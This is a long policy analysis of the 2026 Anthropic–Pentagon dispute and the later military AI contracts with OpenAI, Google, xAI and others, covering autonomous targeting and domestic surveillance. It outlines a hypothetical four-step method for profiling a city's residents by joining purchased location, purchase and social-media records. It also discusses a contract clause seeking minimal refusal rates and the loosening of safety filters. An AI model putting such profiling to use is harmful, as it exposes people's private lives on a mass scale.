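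Neither argument justifies the same degree of autonomy in every attack. A ship's crew must respond immediately to an incoming missile, but a commander attacking a fixed building can often wait for another photograph. Autonomy also carries less risk at sea, far from civilians, than in a town.

American officials have said for years that rivals may force the United States to build autonomous weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, asserted that competitors were using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". One example is the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator.

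The V2U makes it hard to argue that one country's restraint will keep these weapons out of war. But its existence does not show that it chooses targets accurately, or that an American weapon would need a language model to counter it. Electronic jamming, decoys or ordinary air defences might work as well. Countries have reason to prepare defences against a rival's weapon, but only sometimes to copy it.

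Supporters also expect autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people, because software does not panic and can compare more photographs than an analyst has time to view. In a 2018 paper, the US government argued that automated identification and tracking could help weapons hit military targets more accurately, with less risk to civilians.

The Minab school bombing can be used to support either side of this argument. If the preliminary finding is right, people bombed the school after relying on old data, and a program that automatically compared recent satellite images might have warned them. But a fully autonomous weapon using the same old coordinates would have hit the same building, and no officer could have asked for a new photograph first. The 2018 claim is therefore plausible for functions such as checking images, but it is a much weaker argument for removing people from the decision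 to strike.

### How the dispute became a debate about AI warfare

By late May 2026, reporters were using the contract dispute to discuss whether AI should help choose targets at all. Bloomberg's article on the 25-user trial, which The Star carried, was mainly about replacing a supplier, but it also reported that several human rights groups had warned about combining an unpredictable technology with speed and scale. The groups questioned whether militaries could use AI in a way that limited harm to civilians, the wounded and people who surrender.

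The anonymous Pentagon official in the article expected every future conflict to rely more on AI. The official said the department did not want to make wrong decisions in targeting, and considered the technology especially good at repetitive work. The official declined to say whether AI had played any part in the school strike because it was under investigation.

The two sides were addressing somewhat different concerns. Saving staff time on repetitive work is a real benefit, but the rights groups worried about how the military would use the time saved. Officers could check each target more carefully or approve more targets, and replacing Claude with a model from OpenAI or Google would not affect that choice.

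Amodei's interview brought the subject back into the news in June. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, warned that faster targeting could reduce human decisions to little more than a "rubber stamp". The Next Web cited the 13,000 targets to support this concern. It also called Anthropic's position contradictory because the company had refused to support autonomous weapons while its model was part of the targeting platform.

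The number of targets justifies an investigation but does not prove that officers approved them carelessly. The charge of contradiction mixes two objections. Anthropic had never promised to stay out of war, so its conduct was consistent with its stated limit. The better objection is that the limit allowed a kind of targeting in which human control might become very weak, and Anthropic could not see enough of the military's work to know whether this had happened.

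### New rules and a new command

Trump's June memorandum required that the updated directive respect the chain of command and that the Pentagon review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described how the memorandum had put a relatively obscure policy document at the centre of an argument in Washington. The memorandum did not itself tighten or loosen the rule on human judgment. Under a 2023 law, Hegseth must notify Congress's defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why it was made.

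Five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence law that would write "human judgment" into statute. The draft is meant to make the phrase more specific, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

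Such records could help investigators reconstruct a mistaken strike if the rule covered planning software as well as weapons. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses. It would ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not to choose nuclear targets. The office that would check the tests faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, which might leave it with too few people to do the work.

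The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons, urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and recommended a new command for robotics and autonomous systems.

International rules are further off. The United States has taken part in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 but has not supported the ban that about 30 countries want. The talks work by consensus. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but governments had not agreed on one by July, partly because they defined the weapons differently, according to Just Security.

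Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use more drones. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September in a speech at a Marine Corps base in Virginia (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and begin operating by 1 October 2027.

The Pentagon plans to discuss the necessary legal powers with Congress by the end of December and send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials planning it say Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if lawmakers do not act.

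The command's name suggests a sharper change than its mission does. Its official task is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable "unmanned capabilities". A pilot may still steer an unmanned drone and choose its target from a distance, so many of the command's weapons may not be autonomous under Directive 3000.09. If Hegseth wants weapons that choose their own targets, he could readily use them in this command, and Parnell's assurance from February would no longer describe the department's plans.

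## Mass surveillance of Americans

Anthropic's other limit banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that US law already prohibited such surveillance, so the contract did not need to. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as surveillance, because US agencies can buy records about Americans that they might need a warrant to demand from a phone company.

### What the limit covered

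In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported the use of AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". An analyst could therefore ask Claude to translate and summarise a foreign army's intercepted messages. Counterintelligence, or catching foreign spies, can involve watching particular Americans, so Anthropic did not oppose all domestic surveillance.

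Amodei's example of mass surveillance was the government buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which AI could assemble into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He did not say how many people must be surveilled for it to count as "mass".

Anthropic may also have accepted some work on Americans' private messages. According to a New York Times report cited in ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the company did not object to its tools being used on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which can include messages between Americans and foreigners. The two civil liberties groups supported Anthropic in court, but wrote that the report raised "important questions" about the limits Anthropic had set.

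### What US law forbids and permits

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a warrant. In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect some records people had shared with a third party, such as a bank or phone company. The Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a phone's location history. It stressed how easily the government could reconstruct anyone's movements, including those of people who were not suspects at the time.

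The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency considers *Carpenter* a narrow ruling that does not address data purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has suggested other ways around the ruling, including the theory that a company selling the data can consent without asking the people concerned.

Congress has not closed this gap. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what the government can demand from communications providers, but it does not cover data brokers, the companies that compile and sell personal records. ACLU and CDT described several Pentagon purchases:

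- By January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency had been buying phone-location data for two and a half years. It kept the US locations in a separate database, which staff could search with internal approval alone.
- Military customers bought locations from X-Mode, a company that gathered them through ordinary apps, including a popular Muslim prayer app.
- The NSA and four other parts of the department bought access to internet traffic records, which can reveal the websites a person visits.

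A 2016 Pentagon manual treats information on sale to the public as "publicly available". Staff may deliberately collect such information about Americans if they reasonably believe a departmental function requires it. A 2022 intelligence report, cited by The Spokesman-Review, acknowledged that data from commercial brokers was "generally less strictly regulated".

Agencies also obtain Americans' messages while spying on foreigners. Section 702 of FISA lets them target foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The two groups say there are nearly 300,000 targets and that the agencies collect hundreds of millions of communications a year. If an American emails a target, the agencies can collect that email too. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says the FBI, NSA and CIA "routinely" search this material for Americans' messages without a warrant (cited in Malay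 Mail, 2026).

Judges disagree about whether those searches need a warrant or a recognised exception. According to Brookings, a federal appeals court opinion in 2019 and a trial court ruling in December 2024 supported the argument that they do, but the special court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance rejected it.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, the day after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198 (Foundation for American Innovation, *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance*, 2026). Collection continued under existing court orders, which allow it until 17 March 2027. The NSA also collects communications outside the United States without warrants, under Executive Order 12333. News reports in 2013 said one such programme collected nearly 5 billion phone-location records a day, some of them about Americans.

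### Joining the records of a city

Amodei's claim that AI changes what is possible depends on combining records that reveal little separately. In an invented example, an agency buys location records for 600,000 phones in one city, with no names attached. It also buys card-purchase records, which do have names, and copies the residents' public social media posts. Turning these into profiles takes four steps:

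1. Software finds where each phone spends the night and matches the address to a list of residents, leaving a few possible owners.
2. It compares the phone's movements with the purchases. If one phone in 5,000 is in a given shop when a customer pays, about 120 phones besides the customer's will match by chance. A second purchase elsewhere reduces the expected number of chance matches to 0.024, so two purchases are usually enough to name the phone's owner. Couples who shop together need more.
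3. A language model uses names, photographs and places to find the owner's social media accounts, then reads the posts for opinions and friendships.
4. The model writes a profile covering the person's job, place of worship, medical visits, political meetings and contacts.

If an analyst needed eight hours for each profile, profiling the city would take 4.8 million hours, or about 2,700 people working for a year. If a model needed two minutes for each profile and the agency ran 1,000 copies at once, the work would take 20 hours. The agency could then repeat it every week.

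Agencies could do the matching in the first two steps before Claude existed, because it does not require a language model. Anthropic's claim is stronger for the last two steps, which previously required a person to read the posts, resolve doubtful matches and write up the result.

A fast system can also make mistakes about many people. If it confused one resident with another in 2% of the profiles, 12,000 people would have false records. The ACLU and CDT cited at least 12 known wrongful arrests in the United States in which police relied on incorrect facial recognition matches.

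Under the government's reading of the law, the agency could obtain all three sets of records. The Pentagon's manual might stop the agency if no departmental function required a profile of the whole city. A court might also decide that combining the records was a search, since *Carpenter* was about how much a collection of locations reveals. But the two groups wrote in March that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had yet addressed AI's ability to build such profiles in bulk. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have used Claude in this way.

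### The case against relying on "lawful"

An "any lawful use" clause would permit the city project if the government's reading of the law is right. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and longtime critic of surveillance, told Gizmodo that nobody should allow AI profiles built from purchased data, "regardless of what the current, outdated laws on the books say".

The civil liberties groups also argued that government lawyers stretch the law in secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. For nearly a decade, officials interpreted "relevant" to cover records of almost every phone call to, from or within the United States. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed this bulk collection in 2013. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, government lawyers also secretly approved warrantless wiretapping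 by the NSA.

People can rarely challenge such programmes, because the government often does not tell them it has collected their data. If they sue anyway, the government argues that they cannot show it watched them, or that a trial would expose state secrets.

The groups chose examples that suited their case, and the phone-records programme also shows that courts and Congress can curb surveillance. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and Congress voted to end it. But both acted only after a leak. Before then, a supplier with an "any lawful use" clause would have had no contractual reason to keep its model out of the programme, because the government considered it lawful.

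After their March brief, the ACLU and CDT filed another with the D.C. Circuit on 22 April. In June, the ACLU and other organisations made a similar case to the California court, according to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026). The groups wanted to show that Anthropic had spoken out on a matter of great public concern. Anthropic did not ask the judges in either lawsuit to decide whether AI surveillance of Americans was legal, so even a complete victory would not have closed the gaps in the law.

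### The replies to Anthropic

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief technology officer also considered a further restriction unnecessary because the law and department policies already barred the practice. According to an analysis in Just Security, most other AI companies, including OpenAI, accepted this view, but its weakness is that officials may not count buying and using commercial data as surveillance. If they don't, the Pentagon could carry out the city project without breaking its word.

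Outside experts disagreed about how likely such use was. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reported that Owen Daniels of Georgetown University thought it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. The surveillance researcher Matthew Guariglia thought people should consider what the government could already do, because uses tend to follow once the infrastructure exists. Daniels's judgment is reasonable for early 2026, but the Pentagon's intentions could change while a contract is still in force.

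Only Congress and the courts can set a rule for every supplier, and Amodei seems to agree that legislation is necessary. On 10 June he published policy proposals that included closing the "data broker loophole", which lets agencies buy data they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain.

The vagueness of "mass surveillance" is a more serious problem for Anthropic. The clearest cases are at either end of this table:

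| Use of a model | US law | Anthropic's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising messages between two foreign generals abroad | Allowed | Allowed |
| Investigating one American suspected of spying, with a court order | Allowed | Apparently allowed, as counterintelligence |
| Searching Section 702 data for one American's messages | Agencies do this without a warrant, but judges disagree about it | Unclear |
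| Identifying everyone at a protest from purchased phone locations | Unsettled | Probably forbidden, though it might depend on the number of people |
| Profiling a whole city from purchased records | Unsettled | Forbidden |

A contract could draw a clearer line by requiring the government to have a reason to suspect each person before examining their records. That rule would forbid the city project and allow the spy investigation, however many people each involved. It would also forbid some work that many people might accept, such as searching travel records for an unknown attacker. The word "targeted" is no clearer than "mass", because officials use it to describe surveillance under Section 702, which collects the messages of many Americans whom nobody suspects.

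### Proposals in Congress

By March, Senate Democrats saw the annual defence authorisation bill as the right place for limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). On 17 March Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026), a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI in three areas. Her press release described one restriction as a ban on using AI "to spy on Americans", which could include watching a single person. Her summary of the bill, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), used the narrower phrase "domestic mass surveillance".

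In June, NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that the Senate committee's starting text for the defence bill contained language from Slotkin's proposal. Slotkin took this as a sign of bipartisan agreement, but that language may not have included the surveillance ban.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a separate bill, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, on 2 June. It would also prohibit using AI for mass domestic surveillance. She had no co-sponsors and planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

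A House amendment submitted later that month listed domestic surveillance and profiling among the risks of advanced AI (House Rules Committee, 2026). It covered only activities that "implicate the Fourth Amendment or applicable Federal privacy law". If the Pentagon is right that buying data implicates neither, the amendment would not cover the practice that worried Amodei most.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. The bill was still pending on 18 November, when *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan by Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, to attach a renewal of Section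 702 to it.

Supporters of renewal want to act before the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, meets in January. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects the new Congress to pass a "very different" version. Wyden opposes renewal this year without major reforms, and Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Wyden had never felt so close to winning them. One long-sought reform, a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages, would not by itself restrict the purchase of commercial data. For that reason, Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, urged Congress to close both loopholes before renewing Section 702.

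## The new suppliers and their terms

OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI supplied the main alternatives to Claude on classified networks, and all three accepted the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI and Google say they still oppose mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Their contracts determine how far that opposition limits the Pentagon, but only parts of those contracts are public.

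### xAI and OpenAI sign in February

xAI signed first. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that a defence official had confirmed the agreement, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. xAI accepted "all lawful use", and its other terms are not public. The company also seemed the most willing to work on weapons. Axios had reported that it was the only leading AI company bidding directly in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI's part in that contest was to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets.

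On 23 February, a source said OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal". They reached a deal four days later, on the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the agreement "definitely rushed".

OpenAI explained its reasons the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said the military needed strong models because adversaries were adopting AI, and that it wanted to ease the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. Money was probably not its main reason, since the agreement expanded a contract worth at most $200 million, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported that OpenAI had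 announced $110 billion in new funding that same Friday.

The text that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", with these conditions:

- Weapons: the models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
- Other high-stakes decisions: the models may not take decisions that the same rules reserve for a person.
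- Intelligence: any handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes and the department's directives, and the models may not carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.
- Policing: the Pentagon may not use the models for domestic law enforcement except as the law permits.

"Private information" might not include the records that data brokers sell to anyone who pays. According to Fortune (2026), even a complete ban on intelligence work under Title 50 of the US Code would not stop a military agency from using AI to analyse commercially available data, because US law treats military activities separately, under Title 10. Legal scholars say the two categories increasingly overlap.

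After widespread criticism, OpenAI announced an addition to its Pentagon contract on 2 March. Under the new text, nobody may "intentionally" use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The two sides had reportedly not signed the new text as of 3 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

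OpenAI also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would not use its services. That promise is not in the clauses the company published. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to Altman, the Pentagon had affirmed it, and that serving those agencies would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract.

### Google signs in April

Google agreed to classified work in the last week of April. Its contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

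The Next Web reported that the contract also says the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance of Americans or to run autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", the usual wording for an obligation. The exception could also permit either use if a person supervises it properly. The wording is broader than OpenAI's in that it mentions target selection as well as the weapons.

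Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relayed this comparison from The Information and quoted Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson called the arrangement responsible and gave logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance as examples of the company's government work.

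Many of Turner's colleagues objected before the deal was public. On 27 April, more than 580 employees (more than 600, according to the Washington Examiner; the lower count is The Next Web's) asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They worked in the company's AI and cloud divisions, many of them at DeepMind, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. They argued that on classified systems harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

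The employees had identified a real weakness, since Anthropic had been unable to see how the Pentagon used Claude, and Google could not veto a use even if it found out about it. Refusing all classified work would have kept Google out of such uses but would not have prevented them, because OpenAI and xAI had already signed. A staff protest led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018, but this time the company confirmed its agreement the day after receiving the letter. It had been more cautious in February, when it left a $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

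### The eight companies announced on 1 May

News outlets give different counts of the companies that joined the classified networks on 1 May. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced seven companies in the morning and added Oracle a few hours later, which explains most of the difference. DW counted seven. The headline of Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* listed six, leaving out Reflection and Oracle.

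The War Department's official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. xAI is not listed under its own name because SpaceX owns it.

Not all eight suppliers offered a substitute for Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael described the group as a mix of companies with proprietary models, suppliers of open-source AI, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA, works on open-source models, but Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that it had not publicly released one. For staff who had used Claude, the obvious alternatives were ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

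The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for Secret data, and "Impact Level 7", a semi-official name for the most classified systems. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The department did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies had clearance to start (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*).

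As evidence of progress, the Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its unclassified portal. Warren objected that this measured how much staff used AI, not how well it worked. The figure also had little to do with most of the eight companies, because Google's Gemini was still the only commercial model on the portal.

On 31 August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok. Vincent attributes the Grok version to a business called Starshield AI. ChatGPT Mil is for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administrative work, such as travel forms. The Pentagon promised "immediate productivity gains" from Grok, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'*.

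### The contracts released to The Intercept

The best evidence of what the companies signed comes from more than 400 pages that The Intercept, a news site, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, though the government blacked out much of the text. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the site's article on the documents, describes the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article quotes the documents directly.

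Besides supplying software, all four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on what their models could do, and send engineers and policy experts to simulated crises known as tabletop exercises. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military missions. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries used AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

Each contract, including Anthropic's, covered refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thought this cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI said they had set. The phrase is weak evidence that the contracts contradicted those limits, because autonomous systems can include supply vehicles and programs that carry out office tasks as well as weapons, and Anthropic had offered to help the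 Pentagon make autonomous weapons more reliable.

The companies also promised to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments instead. A company that hopes to sell its next model has an incentive to play down the model's faults. But the Pentagon has reason to ask developers, because they know things about unreleased models that outsiders cannot.

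OpenAI's amendment of 27 February is the only released contract that covers work on classified networks. It lets the company place engineers with combatant commands and other military units to help staff install and use the system. It also has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section. The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the missing section does not show that they accepted weaker oversight.

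The same release includes a disputed contract amendment, numbered P00003. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that it contains a clause requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of the amendment that day.

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft and removed it when the company objected. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release is labeled "draft". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon investigated.

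The lawyer's reversal leaves the final wording uncertain, but OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for the clause. OpenAI presents its safety filters as a main protection against misuse, and a filter that almost never blocks anything would offer little. The Pentagon may, however, only have wanted to stop pointless refusals of ordinary military questions.

### The terms compared

The table compares the new suppliers' known terms with Anthropic's limits before the break. Google's terms are taken from wording quoted in news reports, and xAI's mostly from what officials have said.

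| Company | "Any lawful use" | Surveillance of Americans | Use of force | Who enforces the terms | Changing safeguards or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Refused | Ban on mass surveillance | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic, through the contract, but it could not see prompts | Both sides had to agree to change the limits |
| OpenAI | Accepted, with conditions | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI says its filters and cleared staff do; the contract's oversight section is secret | OpenAI says it controls its safeguards and could end the contract after a breach |
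| Google | Accepted | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without appropriate oversight | Same wording for autonomous weapons, including target selection | No right to veto lawful decisions | Must help adjust filters on request; exit terms not public |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Accepted | Apparently refers to existing law | Apparently refers to existing law | Agreed "safety mechanisms", with no public details | Not public |
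| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | "Lawful operational use", according to the Pentagon | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The xAI entries are based on a post by Jeremy Lewin, a senior official responsible for foreign assistance, which Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI* quoted. Lewin wrote that xAI and OpenAI had both accepted contracts that cited existing legal authorities and included agreed safety mechanisms. Emirates 24/7 reported that one of the eight companies, which it did not name, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

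Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether he had offered any company terms that he had not offered Anthropic in February.

### Whether OpenAI's agreement is safer than Anthropic's

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's". Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", meaning measures that look protective but prevent little. OpenAI counted contractual bans, technical safeguards and clauses that restate the law together as guardrails, although they work very differently.

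Suppose an analyst wants to use purchased phone records to track 5,000 people who attended a protest. If the contract only restates the law, the analyst can proceed unless government lawyers consider the project illegal. A contractual ban applies even if the lawyers approve, but someone at the company has to discover the breach and object. A technical filter can stop the analyst immediately if it detects the task, but it may fail to do so if the analyst uploads a table of device numbers and asks only which ones moved together.

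OpenAI's clause on weapons mostly restates the law. Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that have passed review to choose their own targets, so OpenAI's ban, which applies only where policy "requires human control", may not cover them. Anthropic's limit would have forbidden such weapons without human supervision. OpenAI describes its position as "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", which is much broader than the clause it published. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* also says that OpenAI's contract permits any use that complies with the law and Pentagon policy, even where Anthropic's would not.

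OpenAI replied that its contract locks in the laws and policies as they stood in February, so the government cannot loosen the contract's limits by changing those laws or policies. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the 2023 date of Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing, but the ban itself refers to law and policy without a date. Trump has since ordered a new version of the directive, so OpenAI and the government could disagree about which version applies.

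OpenAI's technical argument is better. It supplies its models only through the cloud and says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself. That is largely true of a drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio. But a gun on a ship or at a base could stay connected and take instructions from a model in a data centre. Cloud-only supply may therefore make some autonomous weapons impractical, but it does not justify OpenAI's assurance that autonomous use "cannot happen".

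The March addition may restrict surveillance more tightly than Anthropic's limit. It does not contain the word "mass", so tracking even one American with purchased data could violate it. However, the clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so government lawyers could argue that it still allows lawful tracking. Because it uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it also does not cover Americans whose data the military collects while watching somebody else. When OpenAI restated its limits in September, its spokesperson mentioned mass domestic surveillance but not purchased data.

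OpenAI appears to have better means of detecting misuse than Anthropic did. Anthropic's bans had no technical safeguard behind them, while OpenAI says it runs classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses, and keeps cleared staff "in the loop". Under the released contract, though, the engineers' job is to help the military use the product, so they may notice a violation but are not independent inspectors. OpenAI could end the contract if it discovered a breach.

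Lewin's account also casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim. Lewin wrote that Anthropic had been offered the same "compromise" and rejected it, which suggests that Anthropic considered the terms weaker than its existing ones. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. Lewin wrote this before the March addition on purchased data, so Anthropic may not have rejected the version OpenAI eventually got.

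"Safety theater" is a fair description of the weapons clause if the Pentagon's own policy is the only limit on it. The term is too harsh for the filters and the March addition, because they could prevent some uses that government lawyers would allow, but outsiders cannot confirm how well either works. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only "snippets" of the contract, and the September release left the oversight section secret.

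### The case for several suppliers

Michael's best argument for the new agreements is that the military should not depend on one model. In September he told reporters, including Vincent, that doing so had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". If the only model had been Gemini or another product, and it had fallen behind its rivals, military staff would have been stuck with it. Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop in May that a wider choice was "long overdue".

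Using several suppliers makes the Pentagon less likely to lose all its good models at once. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance in any year of withdrawing, failing a security review or falling badly behind. With one supplier, the Pentagon would have a 5% chance each year of losing its only good model. With three suppliers whose failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000.

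Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon less than it might seem. The suppliers may depend on the same cloud provider or the same chips, so a single fault could affect all of them. Even with a signed agreement, the Pentagon must install a replacement model before it can use it. Removing Claude took about seven months, and a spare model that took that long to install would be little help during a war.

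Michael's reasoning is also a better argument for adding suppliers than for removing Claude. He said that the leading model changes "every month" and maybe every week. If so, excluding a leading company makes the Pentagon more likely to lack the best available model at times. The NSA's reported use of Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong cyber capabilities, suggests that at least one part of the department did not want to wait for an equivalent.

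Michael's prediction in May that rivals would soon match Mythos is harder to judge. The close scores in October's planning test are consistent with rivals catching up quickly, but the test did not include Mythos or measure skill at finding software flaws, where Mythos stood out.

Having several suppliers also strengthens the Pentagon's bargaining position. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Buyers ordinarily use competition to get better terms, but here the better terms were fewer limits on use. All eight companies had agreed to lawful operational use, so the Pentagon had more models to choose from but little variety in the conditions attached to them.

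### The cost of running many models

Each additional model needs its own security checks, prompts and tests. As a hypothetical example, if the military had 200 automated workflows and retested each one whenever a model changed, one model with six updates a year would require 1,200 tests annually, and three would require 3,600. The amount of testing therefore grows with both the number of suppliers and the frequency of updates. Hegseth's goal of installing new models within 30 days of their release leaves little time for this work.

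The Pentagon could reduce the load by assigning each workflow to one main model and testing a second as a backup, but it would still need enough specialists. After the 2025 awards, Khlaaf warned in comments republished by the AI Now Institute that the department had recently halved its main testing office. The Brennan Center found that the Pentagon had sharply cut its testing of major weapons systems, and questioned whether the department could get the data it needed to monitor AI systems whose workings the companies keep secret.

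Warren asked Hegseth how the department chooses a model for a particular job and what tests it runs to compare the models' accuracy. Without such tests, staff may choose the fastest model or the one they know best.

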